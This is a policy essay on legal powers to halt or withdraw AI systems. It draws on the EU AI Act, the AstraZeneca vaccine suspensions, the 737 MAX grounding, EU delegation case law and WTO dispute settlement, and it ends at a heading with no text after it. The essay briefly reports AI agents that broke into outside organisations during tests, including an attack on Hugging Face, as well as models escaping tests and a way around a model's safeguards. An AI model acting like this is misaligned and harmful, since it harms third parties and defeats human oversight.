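*Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about an EU-wide danger, the Commission may also request measures to reduce the risk. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding commitments instead. The article sets no deadline for these steps.

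The Act lets the Commission fine a company that doesn't comply with the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That may not be enough to secure compliance, because a company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose 3% of its turnover in about eight weeks of withdrawal and might prefer a single fine to a longer halt. For the AI products it supervises, the AI Office can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company disobeys, which is harder to treat as a one-off expense.

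A US case suggests that even a request not backed by a fine can work. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because the US government asked it to, although the company objected and the arrangement was voluntary. But delaying a release is much easier than recalling a model that businesses already depend on. If a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can stop offering new copies, but neither it nor the Commission can retrieve those already downloaded.

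### Whether anyone has used these powers

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December there was no public report of a national ban under Article 79, a Commission review under Article 81 or a request to withdraw a model under Article 93, so those powers are untested.

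The first test may come from the summer's hacking incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers disagree about this. The main difficulty is probably that the Act excludes most research and testing done before a product reaches the market.

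Even if the Act applies, its remedies are poorly suited to the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test, so taking a model off the European market would not have stopped them, and the AI Office's inspectors may enter premises only in the EU. An AI treaty that covers testing needs a power to halt the test itself, and the state where the computers are located has to accept that power in advance.

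Staffing may also be a limit. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect. The July amendments promise the AI Office "adequate resources" but give no figure. They also allow it to recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

### The AstraZeneca suspensions

The AI Act's shortest deadline for reviewing a contested ban is 60 days. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole EU, took about a week to review the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine in March 2021.

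| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 March | Austria stops using one batch after a vaccinated person dies |
| 11 March | Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspend the vaccine after reports of blood clots |
| 15 March | Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspend it |
| 18 March | The EMA concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| 19 March | Germany, France and Italy resume, with France limiting it to people aged 55 and over |
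| 7 April | The EMA lists unusual clots with low blood platelets as a very rare side effect |
| 14 April | Denmark stops using the vaccine permanently |

In March the EMA found no increase in the overall risk of blood clots. It did find a possible link to rare kinds of clot, based on 25 cases among about 20 million people vaccinated in the European Economic Area and Britain. Its April review covered 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people.

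The national authorities were therefore right that there was a problem. Germany had seen seven cases of a rare brain clot among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when about one would have been normal. The side effect would have taken longer to find if doctors and regulators had not been willing to raise the alarm over seven cases.

But suspending the vaccine for everyone was a poor response. Covid was killing several hundred people a day in Italy alone, and there were not enough doses of other vaccines to make up the shortfall. Davide Faranda and colleagues estimated in the journal *Chaos* that interrupting vaccination in France and Italy would cause more deaths from Covid than it prevented from clots, even on pessimistic assumptions about the side effect. Their model was rough, and most countries made up the missed appointments fairly soon. Still, it was clear enough that the benefits outweighed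 the risks for older people, who were most likely to die of Covid and seemed less prone to the clots. Several countries later restricted the vaccine by age, which might have been a better first response.

Governments also copied one another. The head of Italy's medicines agency called his country's suspension a political choice, made because Germany and France had suspended the vaccine. At least one of the four large countries that suspended it on the same day was therefore mostly reacting to the others, even though the suspensions looked like four independent judgements that the vaccine was dangerous. A treaty could discourage this by requiring each state that joins a halt to say what evidence it has of its own.

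The suspensions coincided with a sharp loss of confidence in the vaccine. In a YouGov poll published on 22 March, 61% of French respondents considered it unsafe, up 18 points since February. In Germany 55% did, up 15 points, and the share rose 27 points in both Italy and Spain, to 43% and 52%. In Britain, which never suspended the vaccine, 77% still considered it safe. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the halts, because the clots were in the news everywhere and Britons had other reasons to favour a vaccine developed at Oxford.

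The damage also seems to have been narrower than many feared. Sønderskov, Dinesen and Østergaard surveyed Danes before and after their country's suspension and found that willingness to be vaccinated against Covid held up. Denmark had other vaccines to offer and high trust in its health authorities, so the result may not apply to France. But it suggests that a halt can ruin one product's reputation without discrediting the whole programme.

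The EMA could not make any government resume using the vaccine. EU law decides whether a vaccine may be sold, but each government runs its own vaccination campaign, and Denmark left this vaccine out of its campaign. A Commission decision under Article 81 of the AI Act would be stronger because it would oblige a state to lift an unjustified ban, though it would not require any public body to use the AI system again.

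### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two years earlier, national authorities had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX while its home regulator was still defending it. Software on the plane called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on just one sensor at a time, and that sensor could fail.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
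| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft |
| 12 March 2019 | Britain, France, Germany and others ground it, followed that evening by the EU's aviation agency, EASA; the US regulator, the FAA, finds "no basis" for doing so |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounds it, and the United States follows within hours |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA allows it to fly again |
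| 27 January 2021 | EASA does the same |

The regulators had much the same facts on 12 March, but the FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes had a common cause before it would ground the plane, while the others wanted evidence that they didn't before they would let it fly. The second approach was better here, because a new type of aircraft had crashed twice in five months and airlines could use other planes for a few days.

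Acting two days before the FAA probably had only a modest direct benefit. The MAX had crashed once in the 132 days since the first accident. At that rate, two more days of flying worldwide carried about a 1.5% chance of another crash, or an expected loss of roughly two lives. The groundings helped more by isolating the FAA, which must have made its position harder to hold. When the FAA changed its mind, however, it cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

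No regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash, which reflects less well on the foreign regulators. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Other countries had largely accepted the FAA's original approval, so dozens of regulators that could each have halted the plane were relying on the FAA's judgement.

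That judgement in turn relied heavily on Boeing. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the company pays them. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing was certifying it properly. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. An FAA office of a little over 40 people was supposed to oversee about 1,500 such employees.

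A committee of the US House of Representatives reached harsher conclusions in September 2020. It found that some of these employees had known of problems and not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 and, among other changes, gave the FAA a say in who does the delegated work.

Delegation is hard to avoid, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's did, and AI companies likewise know their models better than regulators do. Under the AI Act, the companies that make most kinds of high-risk system will check their own compliance. Where the Act requires an outside check on a system the AI Office supervises, the Commission must give the work to a private testing body, which the AI company pays directly. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if it notices that the body is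 doing it badly. Given what happened with the MAX, it would be prudent for the regulator to choose the tester and pay it from a levy.

EASA applied that lesson to the restart and told the FAA that it would not delegate the approval of Boeing's changes to the MAX. It finished its review ten weeks after the FAA, and China's airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023. Having each regulator decide separately was slow and expensive, but the first approval had failed because so many of them had relied on a single regulator's judgment.

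The two halts also differed in the harm they caused. Grounding one type of aircraft for two days inconvenienced passengers, whereas stopping a scarce vaccine in a pandemic exposed people to a disease that was killing thousands every day. An authority that halts an AI system should therefore have to report why it thinks the system is dangerous, what people will use instead, and what harm the interruption may do.

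### What an agency may decide by itself

The EMA assessed the vaccine, but governments decided whether to use it. That division partly reflects a rule that the European Court of Justice laid down in *Meroni* in 1958. An Italian steel company had objected to paying a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two bodies set up under Belgian private law to run the levy, and those bodies had made decisions that the High Authority was supposed to make itself.

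The Court annulled the demand for payment. It held that an institution may delegate only powers it has, and must do so expressly. The institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to choose between policies, because it would then no longer be making the choices it is answerable for.

Under *Meroni*, an agency could halt any AI system that rejected more than 5% of genuine travellers, because a court could check the figure, but it probably could not halt whatever it thought was bad for society. Most real emergencies fall between these two cases, and for decades lawyers assumed that *Meroni* left EU agencies very little discretion to deal with them.

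A case about financial markets showed that there was more room to give EU agencies discretion. A 2012 EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict or ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. ESMA's decision would override national ones. Britain, then an EU member, argued that this gave the agency too much discretion, but the Court rejected the challenge in January 2014 (Case C-270/12).

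Its main reason was the number of limits on the power:

- There had to be a threat to the orderly working of markets or to the stability of the financial system, with effects across borders.
- National authorities had to have done nothing, or not enough.
- ESMA had to consider whether its measure would significantly reduce the threat, and whether it would do disproportionate harm to the market.
- It had to consult the EU's board for financial risks and give national authorities notice, normally at least 24 hours.
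- The measure lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it.

The Court also noted that ESMA was a public body created by EU legislation, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*, and that companies could challenge its decisions in court.

This power is the clearest precedent for letting a second body step in when the first fails to act. ESMA must use judgement, because no measurement shows when a market is in danger. But the regulation specifies the questions ESMA must answer, so a court can review how it answered them. A similar clause for AI could let a central agency halt a system if it posed a serious cross-border danger, the national authority had not dealt with it, and the halt would not do greater harm.

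ESMA has used the power sparingly. In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, it required investors to report smaller short positions than before, but left bans on short selling to national authorities, six of which imposed them. One mild use is little evidence of how the agency would act if it had to overrule a government protecting its own companies.

The AI Office doesn't face the *Meroni* problem in the same form, because it belongs to the Commission. For the same reason, only the courts can separately review its decisions. The Commission can reverse a ban imposed by France, but a ban by the AI Office is in effect the Commission's own, so the company must go to the Court of Justice to challenge it.

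### A treaty body with no court behind it

The EU pattern depends on the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company can ask it to annul a Commission decision, and the Commission can sue a state that refuses to lift an unjustified ban. The court may eventually fine the state. Even so, governments have sometimes resisted for years, as some did over national bans on genetically modified crops. A treaty body for AI would start with less authority over its members than the EU has, and probably no court.

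The reasoning in *Meroni* suggests giving such a body less discretion than ESMA has, because wide powers were acceptable only where a court could check how the agency used them. So the treaty itself would have to list the grounds for a halt, the evidence the body must publish and when the halt ends. Any emergency order needs a short expiry date, but the date matters even more without a court, because it ends a mistaken halt even if nobody can overturn it.

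Members could also appoint reviewers in advance, such as a standing panel of three people from states with no stake in the case. The reviewers would need a deadline closer to the EMA's week than to the AI Act's six months, and access to the same evidence as the body that ordered the halt. National courts could enforce the panel's rulings if each member passed a law requiring it. Companies would find this useful because most of their computers and bank accounts are within reach of some national court, but a government determined to ignore a ruling could change its own law.

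The treaty must also specify what happens while the panel deliberates, or if it never reports. The AI Act keeps the national ban in force and treats a failure to object by the deadline as agreement. That works among 27 countries that broadly trust one another's authorities. Among rival states, the same rule would let any state exclude a competitor's AI from its own market and, if the others missed the deadline, from theirs as well. A safer rule would let a national halt stand for a short period in the state that ordered it, and extend it to other countries only after the panel had examined the evidence.

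## Settling disputes over a halt: the World Trade Organization

A state that thinks another's halt was a pretext needs somewhere to complain, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) is the nearest thing to a court for such disputes to which the United States, China and the EU all belong. Its members have agreed on common trade rules, and one member can bring a case against another for breaking them. Banning a foreign AI service might already break those rules if the state had promised to keep that part of its market open, although no government seems to have tested this.

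The WTO's procedure worked well enough for more than twenty years that several of its features are worth copying. But it is far too slow for an emergency, and since December 2019 a member that loses a case has usually been able to block the ruling by appealing.

### From complaint to retaliation

Brazil's complaint against the United States is at an early stage. The United States has put extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods, with some exemptions, after two investigations under its own trade law. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a complaint begins with consultations, which the two governments held on 25 September 2026 without success. On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel to judge the case, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed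 by the United States* (2026). The United States can block the request only once. If Brazil asks again at the next meeting, the members must create the panel unless all of them, including Brazil, agree not to.

A panel usually has three members, and nationals of the countries in the dispute can't serve on it unless both sides agree. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The WTO's members adopt the final report unless they all agree to reject it. The loser then gets time to comply. If it doesn't comply, and the two sides can't agree on compensation, the winner may retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation has to be equivalent to the harm the loser's measure is doing, and an arbitrator settles any argument about the amount.

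| Stage | Time under the treaty | Average in practice, 1995 to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant may ask for a panel | 5.4 months until the panel existed |
| Panel | At most 9 months | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | Normally 60 days, never more than 90 | 4.3 months |
| Time to comply | Guideline of at most 15 months | 9.7 months if the two sides agreed on it, 11.5 if an arbitrator set it |
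| Ruling on whether the loser has complied | 90 days | 13.2 months |

Panels have also become slower. The Cato Institute (2019) found that the first ten took 226 to 455 days, while the ten most recent at the time took 365 to 1,117.

The treaty has a faster track for urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods. The complainant can ask for a panel after 20 days, and the panel aims to report within three months. Even on that timetable, a ruling on whether a country should have let in a shipment of fruit would take nearly four months, plus the time needed to choose the panel.

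### Why a wrongful measure costs so little

A WTO panel that finds a breach recommends that the member bring its measure into line with the rules, and it normally awards nothing for past losses. Retaliation covers only the harm that continues after the deadline for compliance.

Suppose a state wrongly bans a foreign AI service, and the provider loses $10 million a month. On average, consultations take 5.4 months, a panel 17.1, an appeal 4.3 and the compliance period set by an arbitrator 11.5, for a total of 38.3 months. If the state lifts its ban on the last day, it owes nothing for the $383 million the provider has lost.

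The WTO may never judge a short-lived measure. The United States ended a 10% import surcharge on 24 July 2026, while a WTO committee was still reviewing it. The committee's members ended the consultations on 2 October, after noting that the surcharge was no longer in force (WTO, 2026).

A rich member can also choose to leave a breach uncorrected. In 2000 a panel ruled against an American copyright law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying for it. The United States was still filing status reports on the case in June 2026. The EU replied in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) that it would like to resolve the matter "as soon as possible".

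The WTO estimated in a brochure from about 2015 that members comply with about 90% of rulings. But a small country has little leverage over a large one that refuses. Ecuador won the right to retaliate against the EU over bananas, but higher tariffs on European goods would have cost Ecuadorians a lot and the EU very little. The EU didn't change its banana rules until 2011. A small state that relies on American or Chinese AI would be in much the same position as Ecuador.

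There is a decent case for not charging governments for past losses. A government that risked a $383 million bill might hesitate to halt a system it honestly thought dangerous, and few states would sign a treaty that exposed them to such bills. A compromise would be to count losses only from, say, thirty days after the complaint. A state would then pay nothing for a mistake it corrected within that time, but it would pay if it dragged out the case.

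### Acting alone on incomplete evidence

WTO law gives members several grounds for departing from the common rules without asking anyone first. The most useful for AI is Article 5.7 of the agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) measures, which covers food safety and the diseases and pests of animals and plants. It lets a state restrict imports provisionally under four conditions:

- The scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper assessment of the risk.
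- The state bases its measure on the information that is available.
- It tries to obtain the missing evidence.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

A state that fails any of the four conditions loses this defence. In 1999 the Appellate Body ruled that Japan had failed the last two. Japan required separate pest-control tests for each variety of certain imported fruits, but it had not looked for evidence on whether this was necessary and had not reviewed the rule.

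Good evidence is seldom available in the first hours of an AI incident, so a halt clause needs something like Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which lets a state act on a suspicion but obliges it to find out whether the suspicion was right. The state must do so within "a reasonable period of time", which the parties can argue about for years. An AI treaty should specify the number of days.

### Acting alone against a surge of imports

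A WTO safeguard is narrower than the safeguard clauses in EU law. It lets a state temporarily restrict imports that are rising fast, even if the exporters have done nothing wrong. A national authority first has to investigate and show that the increase is causing or threatening serious injury to domestic producers. In critical circumstances the state can raise tariffs before the investigation ends, for at most 200 days. A full safeguard can last up to four years, or eight if extended, and the state must relax it gradually if it lasts more than a year.

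The state is also supposed to offer its trading partners something in return. If the two sides can't agree on what, the exporting countries may retaliate, though often only after three years. A treaty could copy this for halts that are lawful but expensive for the neighbours.

The United States imposed safeguard tariffs on steel in March 2002. The Appellate Body found them unlawful in November 2003, and President George W. Bush lifted them the next month, with the EU ready to retaliate. Foreign steelmakers had paid the tariffs for more than twenty months and got nothing back.

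The ground itself would be a bad one to copy. A state could use it to halt a foreign AI system for taking business from domestic companies, even if the system was safe. Governments may want that power, but it belongs in a trade agreement, where they would not have to justify it as a safety measure.

### Acting alone for national security

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or the arms trade, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments have argued for decades about who decides whether an action meets those conditions.

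A WTO panel first ruled on whether it could review a national security measure in April 2019. Ukraine had complained about Russia's restrictions on goods travelling from Ukraine across Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine a security measure. The panel disagreed. It held that it should judge objectively whether there was a war or an emergency in international relations, but that the state could largely decide for itself what its essential interests were and what was necessary to protect them, provided that it acted in good faith and its measure had some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

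The United States, which took part as a third party, holds that the words "which it considers" govern the whole sentence, so each state judges everything for itself. It has a point about legitimacy, since three trade specialists are poorly placed to tell a government whether it is in danger. But on that reading the list of conditions would have no effect, and any member could cancel its obligations by mentioning security. The Russian case also suggests that a state in a real conflict can easily pass the panel's test.

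Panels applying the test can still reject a weak claim. In December 2022 they ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States had justified on security grounds. They found that the global steel surplus wasn't an emergency of the kind the test requires. The United States said it would not let WTO panels decide its security needs, and it appealed to an Appellate Body that no longer had any members.

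The 2019 test leaves a gap for AI, because a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards might be dangerous without being an emergency *in international relations*. If a panel applied the test to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, the government could lose even if its technical concern was justified. An AI treaty should therefore name the danger itself as a ground for a halt, so that states don't have to present a software fault as a diplomatic crisis.

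The United States has also suggested that trading partners could respond to security measures with a *non-violation* complaint, which alleges that a measure has deprived them of a benefit they expected, whether or not it breaks a rule. A state that loses such a case doesn't have to withdraw its measure, but the panel recommends a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", which may include compensation. This might be the most that a major power would accept for an AI halt on security grounds, since it would keep the final decision about its own safety and negotiate over compensation.

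### Genetically modified crops at three levels

The dispute known as *EC-Biotech* involved national, EU and WTO decisions about the same products. The EU had authorised several genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg then banned some of them at home, using a safeguard clause in EU law. From June 1999 the EU also stopped approving applications for new ones, though it never formally adopted a moratorium.

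The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003. The panel took 37 months from its creation to its report in September 2006, about four times the treaty's limit. It ruled against the EU at both levels:

- The EU-wide freeze had caused "undue delay" in the approval procedure, as had the EU's handling of 24 of the 27 individual applications in the case.
- All nine national bans broke the SPS Agreement, because no proper risk assessment supported them. Article 5.7 didn't save them, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops, so the evidence was not insufficient.

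The panel didn't decide whether the crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval for them at all.

The ruling on delay is useful to drafters because captured bodies usually fail by doing nothing, and the ruling treated a failure to decide as something a complainant could challenge.

The ruling on the bans implies that a member can no longer halt an AI system by pleading uncertainty once a central body has finished assessing it. That would be too strict, because AI models often surprise the people who tested them. In 2008, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body took the more forgiving view that evidence once considered sufficient can become insufficient if new findings cast doubt on the earlier conclusions. A state that halts an assessed AI system should likewise have to present new evidence, without having to show that the original assessment was wrong.

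A body that has to answer to outsiders for a halt needs some power to end it. In this case, the complaint was against the EU as a whole, so the European Commission had to defend the national bans in Geneva. Yet in 2005 the EU's governments had voted down the Commission's proposals to make member states lift bans of this kind.

In 2015 the EU stopped trying to force states to allow authorised crops and passed a law that lets them opt out of growing these crops in all or part of their territory. Their reasons can include land use, farm policy or the effect on local farmers, but mustn't contradict the EU's assessment of the environmental risk. Within months 17 states had used the law, along with Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia.

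The opt-out was a sensible settlement because governments no longer had to invent scientific objections to crops they didn't want. It works because crops mostly stay in the fields where they are planted. The law doesn't let a state keep out imported food made from the same crops. For AI, an opt-out would suit decisions such as whether a country's hospitals or courts use a system, but not an agent that can act in one country from a computer in another. Nobody has challenged the opt-out at the WTO, so it is uncertain whether it complies with the SPS Agreement.

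The original case is still open. In June 2026 the EU reported to the WTO that it had authorised another modified soybean and that its member governments had again failed to reach a clear majority for or against several other crops. The EU maintains that the 2006 ruling doesn't cover its approval system.

### Who can complain, and who answers

Only WTO members can bring a case, which means governments, the EU and a few separate customs territories such as Hong Kong. A company whose product is shut out of a foreign market has to persuade its own government to act. The government may refuse because it has bigger problems with that country, or because it wants to keep the same kind of measure for itself. A citizen or company harmed by its own government's halt has no one to bring a case on its behalf.

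This filter keeps out trivial complaints, but it suits AI badly because the operator and its customers would often have the best evidence about a wrongful halt. A treaty could leave the decision to sue with governments and still let them submit evidence directly to the reviewers. WTO panels may already seek information from anyone they choose.

The national government defending a case answers for its regions and cities. It must take "such reasonable measures as may be available to it" to make them comply, and if those fail, the winner can still claim compensation or retaliate against the whole country. The Canadian province of Ontario, for example, paid high prices for wind and solar power on condition that the generators used locally made equipment. Japan and the EU complained, Canada lost in 2013, and Ontario changed its law the next year.

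Such a rule would work well for AI. A foreign government doesn't need to know whether California or the federal government has the power to lift a halt, and the national government has a strong reason to settle that question. But national governments may respond by taking halt powers away from cities and regions. To prevent that for very short halts, a treaty should exempt them from complaint unless the same body keeps repeating them.

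### How one member stopped the appeals

A WTO member cannot block a ruling on its own, but it can block the appointment of the people who hear appeals, because appointments require consensus. As Appellate Body members' terms ran out from 2017, the United States refused to let the WTO start choosing their successors. By 11 December 2019 the body had only one of the three members it needs to hear a case, and by the end of 2020 it had none.

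The vacancies on the Appellate Body are serious because members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can appeal to the empty body and suspend the ruling indefinitely, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void". Members had done this in 26 cases by the end of March 2025, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI). Two of those cases later ended by agreement, but seven older appeals were also stranded, which left 31 undecided. The United States made another such appeal in 2026, after a panel reported on the tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

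Governments also brought fewer cases, with requests for consultations falling from 105 in 2015–2019 to 38 in 2020–2024. Requests rose slightly in 2025, according to IELP Blog's *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*. Disputes ending in settlement or withdrawal rose from 11 to 20 between the two five-year periods. Some members evidently prefer a deal to an endless appeal. China and Türkiye, for instance, have repeatedly put off adopting a July 2026 panel report on electric vehicles while they negotiate.

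WTO panels have a backup appointment process that the Appellate Body lacks. If the parties can't agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. By 2020, Directors-General had done so for about 70% of panels. Without this clause, a reluctant government could have stopped the whole system at the first stage, years earlier.

### The American criticisms and the replies

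The United States has both procedural and more basic complaints about the Appellate Body. METI lists the procedural ones: the body missed the 90-day deadline, let its members finish cases after their terms had ended, ruled on questions it didn't need to decide, re-examined the meaning of national laws, and treated its past rulings as precedents. The more basic complaint is that it invented obligations no government had agreed to. In October 2026 the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

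It is right about the deadline, since under the treaty an appeal may "in no case" exceed 90 days. Its argument about unnecessary rulings is weaker, because the treaty requires the Appellate Body to address every issue the parties raise.

The charge of inventing obligations is harder to judge, because any court that applies general words has to choose a meaning for them. The best-known example is *zeroing*, a way of calculating whether a foreign company is *dumping*, or selling abroad for less than at home. Suppose a product costs $100 at home, and the company exports one unit at $80 and another at $120. On average there is no dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts the $20 shortfall on the first sale but ignores the $20 excess on the second, so it finds dumping of $20 on $200 of exports, or 10%. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. But under the anti-dumping agreement,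 panels must accept a national authority's reading if the text allows more than one, and some panels thought that it did, so the Americans have a better case here than their critics tend to admit.

The other members answer that the vacancies are a separate matter, because under the treaty they "shall be filled as they arise" and talks about reform don't suspend that duty. On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling them. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States rejected it.

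Members have also tried to meet the criticisms. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted rules that would have restored the 90-day limit, restricted what the Appellate Body could review and denied its rulings the force of precedent. A large majority of members supported them. The United States refused because nobody had discussed why the Appellate Body had broken the existing rules. That is a reasonable question, but the refusal suggests that better drafting alone would not have satisfied the United States. The deadlock also benefits a government that uses many tariffs, which can keep any ruling against them from becoming final.

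### The interim arrangement and the state of reform

In April 2020 the EU and some other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants agree to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitration, under an article of the WTO treaty that allows binding arbitration by consent. The arbitrators are chosen at random from a standing pool of ten. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the MPIA covered 62 WTO members, counting the EU and its 27 states separately, and 60.4% of world trade. China, Japan, Britain and Brazil belong, but the United States and India do not.

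Few cases have reached the arbitrators. METI counted thirteen disputes by March 2025 in which the parties had agreed to use the MPIA or its procedures. Most ended without an appeal, and two produced awards. This may be because members rarely need the arrangement, or because a working appeal makes losing parties more willing to accept a panel's report. Either would be better than having no working appeal, although the MPIA does not help Brazil in its case against the United States.

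Full reform looks distant. In 2022 ministers, including the American one, promised to have a fully working system by 2024. A draft of more than 40 pages followed, but its section on appeals read only "Work in Progress". Members missed the deadline, and a ministerial conference at Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). WTO (2026) reported that the wider reform talks in October had four tracks, none of them on dispute settlement. That subject has separate information sessions, and the one on 27 October covered making panel reports final, which would prevent appeals into the void by abolishing appeals altogether. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years.

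### Halts that last hours

A WTO member has ten days to answer a request for consultations, so a 72-hour halt would end before the state that imposed it had to reply. Reviewers of short AI halts will nearly always be judging halts that have already ended, and the treaty should explicitly allow this. The WTO's Appellate Body held that panels shouldn't make recommendations about expired measures, which the United States considers an error. The American view is better for AI, because a state that halts a system for three days on a pretext can do it again the next month.

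The WTO also forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules and then retaliate. Members can tolerate the wait for a ruling because a wrongful tariff costs money and seldom does anything worse. A state facing a dangerous AI agent won't wait 17 months for a panel. Anyone who wants an AI treaty to ban self-help, including the "Protective Actions" in some of the drafts, has to offer a tribunal that can rule before the harm occurs.

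Retaliation is the part of the WTO system that an AI treaty would need to change most. A WTO member retaliates by suspending some of its own obligations, which usually means raising tariffs. In an AI treaty, the obligations include safety limits, inspections and incident reports, so suspending them would endanger people in countries that had no part in the dispute. India similarly cut off river data when it suspended the Indus treaty. WTO members can't authorise retaliation that the agreement concerned prohibits. An AI treaty could likewise prohibit members from suspending their safety duties and confine retaliation to money or trade.

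The WTO rule that carries over best to AI disputes is that certain steps go ahead unless every member objects. A reluctant state can't stop a panel from starting, and before 2019 it couldn't stop a ruling from taking effect. An AI treaty could apply the same principle on a timetable of days and require the state that ordered the halt to hand over its evidence within 24 hours. It would also need two clauses that the WTO lacks. If members leave a reviewer's seat vacant past a fixed date, a named official should fill it from a list they have already approved. Rulings should take effect at once, even if the loser appeals.

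## A worked allocation for a shared electricity system, tested on four incidents

Suppose three neighbouring states, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign a treaty that requires an AI system to balance their linked power grids. The states, the system and all figures about them are fictional. Electricity makes a good test case because the effects of a mistake on a shared grid can cross a border within seconds, and because EU law already specifies when a national grid operator may refuse an instruction from a regional body.

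### When a European grid operator may refuse

In the EU, *transmission system operators* run the high-voltage grids. Since 2022, *regional coordination centres* have calculated how much electricity can safely cross the borders between those grids and checked the operators' plans for the next day. The operators still control the lines. Article 42 of Regulation 2019/943, reproduced by EUR-Lex (2024), governs disagreements between an operator and a centre.

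A centre issues *coordinated actions* on cross-border capacity and grid security, and operators must carry them out. An operator may refuse only if the action would breach its operational security limits, such as the maximum current a line can carry. It must then report its detailed reasons "without undue delay" to the centre and to every other operator in the region. The centre assesses how the refusal affects the others and may propose different actions. Any operator can also ask for a review, but must keep carrying out the action in the meantime unless doing so would breach its limits.

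On most other subjects, such as when to close lines for maintenance, a centre can only make recommendations. An operator may depart from these for any reason it can justify to the others.

The ground for refusing a coordinated action is suitably narrow, since an operator can't refuse just because the action is expensive. But each operator defines its own limits under an EU guideline, so an operator that wanted an excuse to refuse might set them tightly. "Without undue delay" is also vague for a system in which problems spread in seconds.

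Nobody has tested the refusal rule in the EU's largest region for calculating capacity, which runs from France to Romania. The two centres that serve it reported issuing no coordinated actions there in 2024 (Coreso and TSCNET, 2025) or in 2025 (Coreso and TSCNET, 2026). The procedure for confirming such actions isn't in place yet. In *Regional Coordination Centres’ (RCC) reporting obligations in 2024* (2025), ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, urges the centres to start adopting coordinated actions.

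Operators do override the centres less formally. After a centre calculates the next day's capacity, operators can reduce the figure if they think it is unsafe for their own grids. On Italy's northern borders they did so in 43% of cases in 2024 and 80.7% in 2025. In south-western Europe the 2024 figure was under 9%. The Italian figure for 2025 may be too high, because the records seem to have counted some unchanged capacities as cuts. But the grid was also under strain, and operators often judged that a minimum built into the calculation ignored real risks. The centres planned to replace the method for setting that minimum in 2026.

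### The invented system and its first table

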